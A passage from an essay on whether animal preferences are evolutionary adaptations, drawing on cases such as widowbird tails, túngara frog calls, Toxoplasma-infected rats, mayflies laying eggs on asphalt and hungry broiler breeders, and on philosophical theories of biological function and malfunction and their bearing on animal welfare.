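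This is decent evidence that a working sweet receptor was useful to many carnivores. But if the cat's diet changed first and the loss was harmless, its indifference to sweetness was never selected for and has no function. Repeated losses do not settle this, since useful and harmless losses could both happen many times. Selection can also favor regaining the ability to taste sugar. Birds lost *Tas1r2* long ago, but hummingbirds, which live largely on nectar, have repurposed an amino acid receptor to detect sugar.

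### Why female widowbirds choose long tails

The male long-tailed widowbird of the Kenyan highlands is a small black bird with a tail about 40 centimetres long. In *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird* (1982), Andersson tested whether females' preferences were responsible for the tail's length. According to Stanford University's *Sexual Selection*, Andersson caught nine matched groups of four territorial males. In each group, he cut one male's tail to about 15 centimetres and glued the cut feathers onto another's, lengthening it by about 25 centimetres. The other two males were controls. He cut one's tail and glued it back at its original length, to check whether the operation itself had an effect, and gave the other only a leg band.

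Before Andersson altered the males' tails, the groups did not differ significantly in mating success, which he measured by counting nests with eggs or young in each male's territory. Afterwards, the males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests and those with shortened tails the fewest. The shortened males held their territories as long as the others did, so fights between males are unlikely to explain the difference.

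Andersson's 1982 experiment gives strong evidence that long tails help males attract females. It did not measure what females gain by choosing long-tailed males, and the female preference is an adaptation only if choosy females did better than others because they were choosy. In an interview with Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Andersson 1982*, Andersson noted that the study had no paternity tests, because DNA methods did not yet exist, and that it could not investigate the adaptive reasons for the females' choice. By the time of the interview, nobody had studied mate choice in this species again.

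One possible explanation is that a long tail is hard to grow and display, so females who insist on one get healthier fathers for their young. Another goes back to the geneticist Ronald Fisher. The offspring of choosy mothers and long-tailed fathers carry genes for both the preference and the tail, so C in the equation above is positive. Long tails win mates, so b_t is positive as well. The preference then strengthens even if b_p is zero, that is, even if choosy females neither live longer nor raise more young. (Because each sex shows only one of the traits, the actual change is half what the equation gives.) On this account, the preference is a by-product of the mating success it gives long-tailed males.

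A third possibility is that long tails once helped females recognise males of their own species, and the preference persisted after it stopped being useful. Stanford's page favours the idea that females are choosing good fathers, but notes that the data do not rule out species recognition.

In *Phylogeny and evolution of sexually selected tail ornamentation in widowbirds and bishops*, Prager and Andersson concluded that widowbirds and bishops had a short-tailed ancestor and that female choice for tails arose early. In *Female preferences for long tails constrained by species recognition*, Pryke and Andersson (2008) studied red bishops, short-tailed relatives of the widowbird whose tails differ by only about 5%. Females still seemed to have a general bias towards longer tails. If the bias is older than the long tails, it cannot have originated in any benefit females gained by choosing them.

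### A preference older than its object?

Male túngara frogs call with a falling whine and sometimes add one or more short notes called chucks. Females prefer calls with chucks. In 1990 Michael Ryan and three colleagues proposed that this preference began as a by-product of how the female's ear works, an idea they called sensory exploitation. One organ in the ear is most sensitive at about 2.13 kilohertz, lower than the main high-frequency peak of the average call, at about 2.55. A lower chuck therefore stimulates it more, and larger males make lower chucks. In *Engystomops coloradorum*, a related species whose males make no chucks, the ear has almost the same tuning, at about 2.23 kilohertz, so the tuning seemed to be older than the chuck.

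A behavioural test seemed to confirm it. As Tarano and Ryan (2002) recount, Ryan and Rand added chucks to the calls of *E. coloradorum* males, and females of that species preferred the altered calls. Ryan and Rand concluded that both species had inherited the preference from a common ancestor.

Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, repeated the test and combined the results with those of other researchers. In each trial, a female in a dark chamber could approach either of two speakers, one playing a plain call and the other the same call with one added chuck.

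| Frogs | Do males make chucks? | Females choosing the chuck |
|---|---|---|
| *E. pustulosus* (túngara frog) | yes | 3,135 of 3,662 |
| *E. petersi*, Yasuní | yes | 13 of 15 |
| *E. petersi*, Puyo | no | 15 of 22 |
| *E. petersi*, La Selva | no | 11 of 18 |
| *E. coloradorum* | no | 11 of 20 |
| *E.* species D | no | 6 of 19 |
| *E. randi* | no | 5 of 19 |
| *Physalaemus enesefae* | no | 12 of 27 |

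A statistically significant preference for the chuck appeared only in the two groups whose males make it. One would expect this if the note and the preference evolved together, either through Fisher's process or because chucks advertised good fathers. Ron attributed the earlier result to the energy of the call. Ryan and Rand had added three chucks to the *E. coloradorum* call, which nearly doubled its energy, whereas one chuck adds 29%. Female frogs tend to go towards more energetic calls whatever the notes are.

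The results for *E. randi* weaken the theory in another way, because its females preferred the plain call even though the chuck should have stimulated their ears more. The ear's tuning may well be older than the chuck, but the brain evidently processes the ear's signals further.

Ron's samples were small, however. With 20 females, at least 15 must choose the same call for the result to count as significant. If 70% of all *E. coloradorum* females preferred the chuck, an experiment of this size would miss the preference about 58% of the time. In the two *E. petersi* populations without chucks, 26 of 40 females chose the chuck, which hints at a preference that the analysis coded as absent. Ron accepts that the preference may have come first within the branch that contains *E. petersi* and the túngara frog, but rejects the claim that the ancestor of the whole genus already had it. The data do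 count against that claim, though they are limited. When Ron filled in the untested species at random, the reconstruction came out about even on whether that ancestor had the preference.

In a 2016 interview published in Sridhar's *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990* (2017), Ryan said that the main findings still held and that a review had found a couple of hundred studies supporting sensory biases of one kind or another. Cases in other animals can make the mechanism plausible, but they do not establish it for these frogs.

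### Rats that approach the smell of cats

The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* reproduces sexually only in cats, which catch it by eating infected prey. Rats normally avoid the smell of cats from their first encounter with it, but in 2000 Manuel Berdoy, Joanne Webster and David Macdonald reported that infected rats lose this aversion. They put rats in outdoor pens whose corners smelled of the rat's own bedding, plain damp straw, rabbit or cat. Uninfected rats avoided the cat's corner, and some infected rats preferred it. In a news report, *Parasite deludes rats into liking cats*, Milius gives Berdoy's explanation that a rat caught by a cat carries the parasite into the host where it can reproduce sexually. Webster (2025), in *Who makes the decisions?*, looks back on this research, which she calls "Fatal Feline Attraction".

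Vyas (2015), in *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association*, sets out the general hypothesis that a parasite's genes can alter its host's behaviour for the parasite's benefit. If this is right, the rat's new preference is an adaptation of the parasite rather than the rat. The criteria then apply to *Toxoplasma*, so its ancestral strains must have differed in how they affected rodents, and those that made rodents approach cats must have reached more cats as a result.

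The main evidence for manipulation has been how specific the change is. Sickness might make a rat careless about any danger, whereas a parasite that depends on cats should alter the rat's response to cats in particular. House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011), in *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains of Toxoplasma gondii*, noted that infection did not change rats' responses to other predators' odours or their behaviour in general tests of fear and anxiety. They also found that when infected rats smelled cat, activity changed in brain areas for innate defence and rose in areas involved in sexual arousal.

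Later work has put the specificity of the effect in doubt, at least for mice. In *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, infected mice were clearly drawn to bobcat urine in a simple two-compartment arena. In a larger arena with the smells of bobcat, fox, guinea pig and the mouse itself, the infected mice left their own compartment more readily and spent more time with fox and guinea pig, but showed no special interest in bobcat. The simple arena alone would have seemed to confirm the fatal attraction. The inflammation in the title suggests that an infected and inflamed brain makes a mouse bolder in general. That could still help the parasite, but it could equally be a by-product of infection.

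The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Toxoplasma gondii induced cognitive impairment in rats via dysregulation of dopamine receptors* used six rats in each group. Infected rats' average scores for time near each scent were 37 for cat urine, 26 for dog urine and 23 for water. The spread around the cat and dog averages was about 17, larger than the gap between them. All three strains of the parasite had similar effects, so the experiment showed no variation between strains for selection to act on, though past selection might have removed it. *Effects of stress or infection on rat behavior show robust reversals*, which used groups of seven to ten rats, reports that a disturbance in the surroundings was enough to reverse the effects of infection.

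The laboratory work also has not shown that cats catch infected rats more often than uninfected ones. *Toxoplasma gondii infection enhances the kairomonal valence of rat urine* calls increased transmission plausible but explains that testing it would require comparing how often predators kill infected and uninfected animals, which is hard to justify ethically. Infected males are also more attractive to females, which could benefit the rat as well as the parasite, so part of the change in behaviour may not reduce the rat's own fitness.

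### Are adaptive explanations too easy to invent?

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that biologists treat animals as bundles of separate traits and invent a use for each. When one story fails, biologists look for another of the same kind, so plausibility becomes the only test. Spandrels are the tapering spaces that form whenever a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. Those in St Mark's in Venice carry mosaics that fit them so well that the spaces can seem to have been made for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin did not deny that selection is the most important cause of evolution, but they objected to assuming it in each case before considering by-products, chance and the constraints of growth.

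Research on the peacock's train shows how one adaptive explanation can be proposed in place of another. *Explaining sex* reports that Takahashi and colleagues found no evidence that peahens prefer males with more elaborate trains, and that studies in Britain generally support such a preference while those elsewhere do not. Takahashi and colleagues proposed instead that selection had made females dull, because they nest on the ground and risk being eaten while they sit on eggs.

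The best answer to Gould and Lewontin is that when one adaptive explanation replaces another, the new one can be tested too. If peahens lost an ancestral train, a family tree of their relatives should show it. The energy-budget rule predicted when small birds should gamble on food, and it was testable enough that most later experiments went against it. Comparisons between species undermined the original account of the chuck, and Andersson's experiment with glued tails ruled out a plausible rival explanation. Still, these tests work best on narrow questions, such as whether females respond to tail length. Ordinary experiments on living animals address the broader question of what a preference was selected for only indirectly.

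The dispute has not always been about evidence. Ryan told Sridhar that Paul Sherman, a biologist at Cornell, saw sensory exploitation as an attack on adaptation, and that W. D. Hamilton, a leading evolutionary theorist of the time, saw little value in it. Ryan replied that brains do many things besides choosing mates. A frog's hearing can be an adaptation for one task and produce a preference in another as a by-product. That seems right, and it means we can't say whether something is an adaptation without specifying which part of the animal and which effect we mean.

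These distinctions matter to anyone who bases a claim about value on evolved function. Suppose that getting what a preference was selected to secure is good for the animal. A female túngara frog who picks a male with a chuck may have a preference that was selected to secure a healthy father for her young, or one that was never selected to secure anything. The evidence on this comes partly from an experiment on a few dozen frogs in Ecuador. The view could also imply that being eaten is good for an infected rat, unless the view's defenders add the premise that only the rat's own genes count. And someone who is 60% confident that a preference evolved for a given purpose can be at most 60% confident that an argument relying on that claim is sound.

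## When satisfying an evolved preference harms the animal or its reproduction

Even when a preference is clearly an adaptation, acting on it may do the animal no good today. In the environment where a preference evolved, getting what is preferred, living well and leaving descendants usually go together. A thirsty deer that finds a stream gets what it prefers, feels better and lives to breed. The cases below show that these three outcomes don't always occur together.

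How far satisfying a preference can diverge from living well depends on what living well consists of. Faria (2022) sets out the three main theories in *Moral Considerability*. Hedonism holds that only good and bad experiences matter. Desire-based theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the individual's desires are satisfied. Objective list theories hold that some things are good for an individual whether or not it wants or enjoys them. On a desire-based theory, satisfying a preference is always good for an animal in one respect, but it can still leave the animal worse off by frustrating its other desires. Any plausible version of the three theories counts severe suffering as bad for the animal.

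### Giant eggs and beer bottles

Tinbergen described birds that prefer eggs larger than normal ones. Such an egg is a supernormal stimulus, an object that provokes a stronger response than the natural thing the response evolved for. A likely explanation is that larger eggs tended to hold healthier chicks, so a bird that always favoured the larger egg did well. An upper limit on the preference would have brought no benefit, because no ancestral nest contained a giant egg. *Natural and artificial selection and suffering and well-being* (van Rooijen, 2014) adds that other selection pressures keep real eggs small, since a bird could not brood an enormous one properly. A bird that chooses an experimenter's giant dummy egg over its own therefore loses a chick by satisfying its preference.

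In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), Ng recounts Konrad Lorenz and Tinbergen's finding that a goose will roll ping-pong balls, batteries and beer bottles into its nest as it would a stray egg. If the experimenter takes the egg away halfway through, the goose continues the gentle rolling motion without it. Some biologists infer that this is a mindless routine, in which case the goose has no preference about batteries. Ng, an economist, thinks the inference is too quick, because conscious beings also repeat routines needlessly. When he was learning to drive, he would push in the choke even after seeing that it was already in.

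In the best-known case, male jewel beetles in Western Australia try to mate with beer bottles. The biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported in 1983 that they had found a male doing this on an empty bottle by the road. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) describes how they then set four bottles side by side on open ground. Within half an hour beetles had come to two of them. Gwynne and Rentz saw six males mount the bottles, and each stayed until the biologists pulled him off. One male held on while ants bit his genitals.

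Male beetles tried to mate with beer bottles that were large and golden brown like the females, with a ring of small bumps near the base that resembled the females' dimples. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011), Gwynne says that males evolved to prefer the largest brown female they could find, because bigger females have more eggs. That preference works as long as everything large, brown and shiny is a female. Beer was not the attraction, since the bottles were dry and the males ignored the necks. The role of the bumps is inferred from their resemblance to the dimples. KUNC also reports that brewers removed the bumps and the beetles recovered. Gwynne told Live Science that he could not verify a similar claim that the brewery changed its bottle because of the research.

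A male beetle that tries to mate with a bottle satisfies his preference if it is for a large, shiny brown object, though what he wants is a separate question. Either way, his reproduction suffers, because he fathers no offspring while he is on the bottle. Rentz saw pieces of many beetles around the more attractive bottles, where ants had dragged males off, so some males also died.

### How an ecological trap works

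Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, use "evolutionary trap" for any case in which a cue that animals rely on for a decision has stopped going with the outcome it used to go with. In an ecological trap, the decision is about where to live or breed. Mayflies that lay their eggs on roads are a clear example, and the trap works like this:

1. For many generations, a cue goes with a good place. Light reflected from water is horizontally polarised, which means that its waves vibrate mostly from side to side.
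2. Animals drawn to the cue leave more descendants, so the attraction becomes common. Mayflies develop in water, and females drawn to polarised light found water to lay in.
3. The surroundings change faster than the animals can evolve. People build a smooth, dark road, which also polarises light horizontally.
4. Females choose as their ancestors did. They lay their eggs on the road, and the eggs die.
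5. Selection now works against the old attraction, but it can only favour alternatives that some mayflies already inherit or that mutation supplies. If the population becomes too small before it adapts, it may die out.

According to Robertson and Blumstein (2019), animals in the most severe evolutionary traps prefer the options that are worst for their fitness, which carry the cues that once accompanied the best options.

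Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, tested what attracts mayflies to asphalt beside a mountain creek near Budapest. They spread sheets of different materials on the road and counted the mayflies that landed on a ten-centimetre square in 30 seconds. In fourteen counts on one May evening, 530 mayflies of one species landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. Smell was unlikely to explain the difference, because both plastics were polyethylene. In later trials, matt black cloth about as dark as the black plastic attracted almost none, so darkness did not explain it either. Only the black plastic strongly polarised light horizontally, and when the researchers held it upright, the mayflies did not swarm over it.

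Dry asphalt also polarised light fairly strongly, and wet asphalt almost as strongly as the plastic. Polarisation varied from spot to spot on the rippling creek, so a road might look more like water to a mayfly than the creek does. The tests give good evidence that mayflies mistake roads for water, but they compared artificial surfaces only with one another, so they do not show that mayflies prefer roads to the creek.

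A female mayfly carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and if her preference leads her to lay them on asphalt, they all die. Yet if she feels anything, laying on the road may be no worse for her than laying in the creek. Adult mayflies live only a day or two, and *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* suggests that they may feel little pain when injured, since they have hardly any time left to protect their limbs.

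Some mayflies fly at night and are attracted to bright lights as well as to polarised light. *Method to improve the survival of night-swarming mayflies near bridges* (Egri, Száz and colleagues, 2017) describes how females of one species follow a river's reflection upstream until a bridge interrupts it. Lamps on the bridge then attract them, and they lay their eggs on the road. Egri and colleagues hung two bright lamps beneath a bridge on each of two tributaries of the Danube and switched them off three times during the swarm, which lasted about an hour. While the lamps were on, the mayflies stayed over the river. The first two times the lamps went off, the mayflies flew to the street lamps on the bank, and by the third time hardly any were still flying. The mayflies' preferences stayed the same, but because the brightest light was now over the river, following it led them to lay their eggs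 in the water.

### More descendants and worse lives

Fitness and welfare can diverge even in an unchanged environment. In *How Evolution Can Help Us Understand Wild Animal Welfare*, Graham compares a rat that has many young, only one of which survives, with an elephant whose only calf survives. The two parents have equal fitness, but the rat's other young died early.

In a stable population, each female leaves on average about one daughter who survives to breed. Ng lists 8,500 eggs per spawning for the American lobster and 6,000 to 20,000 per brood for the bullfrog, so nearly all of their offspring die early. Whether that is bad for them depends partly on whether they can feel anything when they die. Faria describes a scientific consensus that vertebrates and octopuses can have good and bad experiences, but the question is open for other invertebrates.

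Ng gives an example of how selection can favour lower welfare. Suppose an adult has ten young, of which three survive to breed. If each survivor's life is worth 2 units of welfare and each early death is worth −1, the total is 6 − 7 = −1. For an adult with five young, of which two survive, the total is 4 − 3 = +1. Animals that have ten young triple in number every generation, while those that have five only double, so the animals with ten young take over. Ng made up the welfare values, and the example proves nothing about real species, but it shows why we cannot infer from reproductive success that animals have good lives.

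An animal that lives long enough to breed may still not have a good life. Van Rooijen suggests that fitter parents may be worse off because they have to work harder to feed more young. If long tails are hard to grow, as one explanation of the widowbirds' mate choice assumes, then a male has to put effort into growing one to win matings. Selection also does little to prevent illnesses that begin after an animal has bred, which helps explain why many long-lived animals develop arthritis. Prey animals may live in constant fear, which is bad for them but helps them avoid predators.

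van Rooijen still thinks that natural selection increases well-being in the long run, because it fits animals more and more closely to their environment. He starts from a definition of well-being as "living in harmony with the environment and itself", and he points out that wild animals don't seem to show the repetitive, pointless movements that are common on intensive farms. That is some evidence that their lives lack one kind of chronic stress. But a frightened, overworked parent can be extremely well fitted to its environment, so the conclusion depends mostly on the definition.

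### Does suffering exceed enjoyment in nature?

Selection affects what happens to animals, and it can also change how strongly they feel about it (Kirkwood 2010, *Darwinian selection, selective breeding and the welfare of animals*). Ng (1995) used this second possibility to argue that nature contains more suffering than enjoyment. He measures an animal's welfare as its total enjoyment minus its total suffering, and he assumes that both feelings evolved to guide its choices.

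Suppose that n animals fail to breed for every one that succeeds. A success enjoys an amount E and a failure suffers an amount S. Producing these feelings uses resources C_E and C_S, such as energy and brain tissue. Ng assumes that:

- selection makes the gap between success and failure, E + S, as large as it can for a given total of resources, C_E + nC_S;
- each additional unit of resources produces less additional feeling than the one before, so the functions are concave;
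- enjoyment and suffering depend on resources in the same way.

It follows that

n · E′(C_E) = S′(C_S),

where E′ and S′ are the additional feeling from a little more of the resource. With eight failures for each success, the body has to pay for suffering eight times over, so the last unit spent on it must produce eight times as much feeling. Because returns diminish, this means spending less on each failure, and each failure suffers less than a success enjoys. Ng expected the number of failures to outweigh this difference, so that total suffering nS would be greater than E. He called the result the Buddhist Premise.

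In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, Groff and Ng (2019) found that this last step fails. The functions in the table all have diminishing returns, and there are eight failures per success.

| Feeling produced by resources C | Suffering of one failure, as a share of one success's enjoyment | Total suffering ÷ total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| C^(1/4) | 1/2 | 4 |
| C^(1/2) | 1/8 | 1 |
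| C^(3/4) | 1/512 | 1/64 |

Groff and Ng show that the result is guaranteed under a stronger condition, that the square of the function also has diminishing returns. The equation above means that n = S′/E′, so nS is greater than E exactly when S·S′ is greater than E·E′. These products are half the slopes of S² and E². Since C_S is smaller than C_E, diminishing returns make the slope of S² larger. C^(1/4) meets the condition because its square is C^(1/2), but C^(3/4) does not because its square, C^(3/2), has increasing returns.

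Nobody knows how the intensity of feeling increases with the resources, C, that an animal spends on it. Groff and Ng think a logarithm, ln(αC + 1), may be the most plausible function, partly because people's perception of differences in length follows a similar pattern. α measures how much feeling an animal gets from its resources, and M is the average amount of resources available per animal. Suffering exceeds enjoyment only if αM is above 5/3 when there are two failures per success, or above about 1.07 when there are a hundred. A larger M shifts the balance towards suffering, but no one has measured αM for any species. Groff and Ng conclude that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to expect either suffering or enjoyment to predominate.

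The correction leaves the overall balance of enjoyment and suffering in nature unknown, so it shouldn't be taken as good news. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* criticises the inference that suffering must be mild wherever it is common. Hunger has to keep an animal looking for food today, however often it has been hungry before, so selection doesn't favour dulling it. A baby sea turtle will probably die soon, but if it survives it may need its flippers for fifty years or more, so it benefits from pain that teaches it to protect them. These objections seem right, and they apply to the model itself, so they don't rescue Ng's original conclusion. The essay quotes Groff as agreeing that such arguments deserve "relatively low epistemic weight". Many animals plainly do starve or die in pain, even in species that reproduce very successfully.

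### Chickens bred to be hungry

Breeding companies have selected broilers, chickens raised for meat, for fast growth and a large appetite. Broilers are slaughtered young, but their parents, called broiler breeders, have much the same appetite and must live long enough to reproduce. If broiler breeders eat all they want, they become too heavy to stay healthy and fertile, so farmers restrict their feed. Van Rooijen points out that these birds may be chronically hungry as a result.

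The appetite benefits the company, because birds that eat more grow faster and bring in money sooner. It also meets the definition of an adaptation. Birds with large appetites grew quickly and companies chose fast growers as parents, so the appetite raised the fitness of the ancestors that had it. If the farmer lets a hen eat freely, she satisfies her preference but becomes unhealthy and has fewer chicks, which lowers her fitness. Rationing her food lets her have more chicks but leaves her hungry, so her welfare is poor either way.

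Hunger is usually useful to a wild bird because it makes the bird look for food, but a rationed hen has nowhere to look. Natural selection would also remove an appetite that made wild birds too fat to breed, since it acts on everything that affects reproduction. Kirkwood quotes Darwin's view that nature therefore produces better-adapted organisms than human breeders, who usually select for one or two features they like. In van Rooijen's example, breeders have selected hens for larger eggs without also selecting for a wider opening to lay them through.

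Human selection can also benefit animals. Van Rooijen notes that individuals that tolerate captivity better are less stressed and may breed more, so their welfare and fitness can increase together. Unlike natural selection, a breeding company has purposes, and it could select for hens with smaller appetites if it accepted slower growth in their chicks.

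## What a biological function is and what "malfunction" means

Breeders selected broiler chickens for large appetites, so when a hen eats until she is too heavy to breed, her appetite is in one sense working as it is supposed to. The argument from evolution to duty relies on this sense of "supposed to" in the step from "this preference evolved because it led rats to sugar" to "this preference is supposed to lead rats to sugar". Philosophers of biology have argued since the 1970s about what such claims mean and what makes them true.

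### Why hearts are for pumping

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors listen to the noise to diagnose disease, but biologists regard pumping as the heart's function and the noise as a side effect. So not everything a part does is its function. Garson (2019), in *The Strangeness of Functions*, adds that a part can have a function it is unable to perform. A stomach that shuts down after a drug overdose still has the function of digesting food, which is why we think something is wrong with it.

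In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if two things are true:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a result of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump. Natural selection explains how this can be true even though a heart must exist before it can pump. A rat has a heart because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which kept those ancestors alive to breed.

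But Wright's test is too easy to pass. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, so the remaining rocks are hard because hardness resists erosion. Yet when a hard rock crumbles, nothing has malfunctioned. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, who developed the selected-effects theory in the 1980s and 1990s, required more than persistence. In Millikan's version, a thing has a function only if it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier things that performed that function, and exists partly because they did. In Neander's version (1991), the function of an organ is what organs of that type did that helped the animal's ancestors and their relatives reproduce, and so caused selection to favour the genes for that type of organ. Rocks have no offspring, so their hardness has no function in either version.

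Garson thinks that limiting functions to things that are copied excludes too much. An infant who learns that a piercing cry brings its father will cry that way more often, and Garson holds that this kind of selection also creates functions. If so, a rat that learns to press a bar for saccharin has a habit whose function is to get saccharin, as well as an inherited liking for sweetness whose function is to get sugar.

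Theorists also disagree about which part of a trait's history determines its function. Some cave fish have useless eyes inherited from ancestors that could see. If a trait's function is whatever first made it common, these eyes are still for seeing, and all of these fish are defective. In 1994 Peter Godfrey-Smith argued instead that a trait's function is whatever recent selection has maintained it for. On that view, the cave fish's eyes have lost their function, and so has the cat's broken sweet-receptor gene. A cat that ignores sugar is therefore not malfunctioning, although a dog born with the same mutation might be.

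Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, combine several versions of the theory into four conditions. Applied to the rat's liking for sweetness, they are:

1. Ancestral rats varied in how much they liked sweet things.
2. A stronger liking made some of them more likely to eat sugar.
3. Eating more sugar gave some of these rats more offspring than they would have had with a weaker liking.
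4. Selection for the liking, because of this advantage, has influenced how common it is today.

If all four conditions are true, the liking has the function of getting rats to eat sugar, but not of getting them to drink saccharin. The conditions also hold for a later step in the same process, supplying the rat with energy. They give no basis for choosing between the two steps, which is a problem for anyone who uses functions to work out what a rat's desire is for.

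### Failing without malfunctioning

On the selected-effects theory, a trait's history determines its function, and its present condition determines whether it can perform that function. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, since all three depend on the past. A damaged heart keeps its history, so it can still have the function of pumping even if it cannot pump.

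A trait can also fail to perform its function when nothing is wrong with it. When a rat drinks saccharin, its taste receptors and reward circuits work just as its ancestors' did, and only the drink is new. Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital N, for the conditions in which a trait performed its function in the past. These need not be the usual conditions. Many rabbits don't escape from predators, but the Normal conditions for a rabbit's escape behaviour are those in which rabbits got away. The Normal conditions for a rat's liking for sweetness include sweet things containing sugar. When the rat drinks saccharin, this liking fails to perform its function but does not malfunction. It would malfunction if the rat's receptors stopped responding to sugar. The preferences of the mayfly on the asphalt and the beetle on the beer bottle also fail without malfunctioning.

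The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies denies that the selected-effects theory can explain malfunction. Ed Brandon's review of Davies's 2001 book, *Norms of Nature*, sets out the argument. Selection acts on a general kind that varies, such as hearts, and favours a narrower kind within it, such as hearts that pump well. The theory takes its standard from the history of the favoured kind. But a heart that cannot pump does not belong to that kind, because pumping defines it, so it is unclear why the standard should apply to that heart.

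A natural reply to Davies is that ancestry makes something a heart, whatever it can do. Millikan's families of traits are lineages of copies, and a broken heart belongs to such a lineage because the animal inherited it from parents whose hearts worked. This seems to answer him, but then facts about descent must supply part of the standard. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction defended*, agrees that historical theories need adjusting and sets two conditions for belonging to a functional kind, which a malfunctioning trait can meet.

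### Theories that look at the present

Other theories define a trait's function by what it does, or usually does, now. They treat a broken heart differently.

| Theory | Why pumping is the heart's function | What is true of a heart that cannot pump |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Ancestral hearts that pumped helped their owners reproduce | It has the function and malfunctions |
| Role in a system | Pumping is the heart's part in circulating the blood | It no longer plays that part, but it breaks no standard in nature |
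| Organisational | Pumping helps maintain the body, which maintains the heart | It fails to help maintain the body |
| Goal contribution | Pumping regularly helps animals survive and develop | It fails to pump at the right rate in a situation that calls for it |

Robert Cummins (1975) introduced the view of function as a role in a system, in which a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the whole that a researcher wants to explain. This definition counts a great many things as functions, including the heart's noise, which contributes to a doctor's ability to diagnose disease. Davies narrows the account to systems with several levels, in which the activities of the parts produce a capacity of the whole. The water cycle has no such levels, so under this restriction clouds do not have the function of watering plants.

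Davies (2014), in *Functions*, argues that this account can also cover evolutionary history. To explain how a population of rats evolved, we can treat the population as the system and the rats with a stronger liking for sweetness as one of its parts. In Davies's view, the selected-effects theory then adds only the idea of a standard, which he rejects. Garson, in *How to be a function pluralist*, would keep both theories because biologists ask two different questions. Tim Caro and colleagues wanted to know why zebras have stripes, so they collected data on where biting flies used to live. Kathleen Prudic and colleagues wanted to know how the eyespots on butterfly wings help butterflies survive now, by drawing attacks away from vital organs.

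Supporters of the organisational theory, including Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno, start from the fact that a body and its parts keep each other going. The heart supplies the body with oxygen, and the body keeps the heart alive. The theory works well for a wild rat's liking for sweetness, which brings in energy, but less well for a trait that helps an animal reproduce while harming its own body. If the widowbird's long tail is as hard to grow and display as some biologists think, it does little to maintain the male, yet attracting females clearly seems to be one of its functions.

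The goal-contribution theory avoids this difficulty by counting reproduction among an organism's goals. Dong and Piccinini list four goals in *Rethinking Biological Functions*: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A function is a regular contribution to one of them. They also require a trait to perform at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation, so digestion that slows during hard exercise is not malfunctioning, because the muscles need the blood more. This seems an improvement on any account that treats every drop in performance as a failure.

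### Selection without a stable environment

The strongest argument for selected effects is that they explain why a trait exists, whereas the noise of the heart does not explain why hearts exist. Christie and colleagues argue that selected effects often fail to explain this. Suppose that stripes spread among zebras because biting flies avoid them. If the flies' preferences never change, the function of the stripes explains well why zebras have them. Now suppose that flies evolve to land on whatever pattern is most common. Stripes then reduce bites only because most other animals are plain, and they would increase bites if most animals had them. All four conditions hold in both cases, so the function is the same, but the explanations are quite different.

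They also have a real example. Gouldian finches in northern Australia have either red or black heads, in a ratio of about one to three. Red-headed birds are aggressive and take nest holes from black-headed ones, which put more effort into raising their young. Biologists model such contests with the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk takes everything from a Dove, two Doves share, and two Hawks fight, with the loser paying C. Suppose that V is 2 and C is 8. When two Hawks meet, each gets (2 − 8)/2 = −3 on average. If a fraction p of the population are Hawks, the average payoffs are

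Hawk: −3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 5p

Dove: 0 · p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − p

Hawks and Doves do equally well when the proportion of Hawks, p, is 1/4. Below that, Hawks do better and spread, and above it, Doves do. The function of the red-headed birds' aggression is to win nest holes, but this alone does not explain why a quarter of the finches are aggressive, since it would be just as true if all of them were.

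Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, replies that a function is never the whole explanation. Even for a trait that every member of a species has, biologists need to know which alternatives existed and how animals inherited them. Understanding the finches requires knowing that aggression wins nest holes, and in Okasha's view that is enough for aggression to have a function. Garson also treats function as only part of the explanation, and points out that selection can keep a trait rare. Among ruffs, a species of wading bird, about 1% of males look like females, and their unusual features still have functions.

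These replies defend the theory by weakening its conditions for having a function. Kingsbury argues that any degree of selection is enough to give a trait a function, even if the trait spread mostly by luck. But *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection* argues that if the effect is only one of several factors needed to explain the trait, defenders must say why that factor, rather than another such as the trait's rarity, determines what the trait is for.

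Okasha thinks a different kind of case is more serious. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are very aggressive, defend large territories and beat the milder blue males. Yellow males look like females and sneak matings on orange males' territories, but they lose to blue males. As in rock-paper-scissors, no type wins for good, and each spreads and then declines in turn. At any time, most males are using a strategy that is losing ground. Okasha concludes that the strategies have no functions, but the theory gives each one a function because selection has favoured each at some time. Requiring a trait to be useful now would not help much, since the functions would then appear and disappear with the cycle.

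The dispute matters more for some preferences than for others. A spiteful preference like the one in the fishing game spreads only while it is rare, so its function would explain how common it is no better than winning nest holes explains the number of red-headed finches. The rat's liking for sweetness is much closer to the simple case, because sugar feeds a rat no matter how many other rats like sugar.

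### Is selection needed at all?

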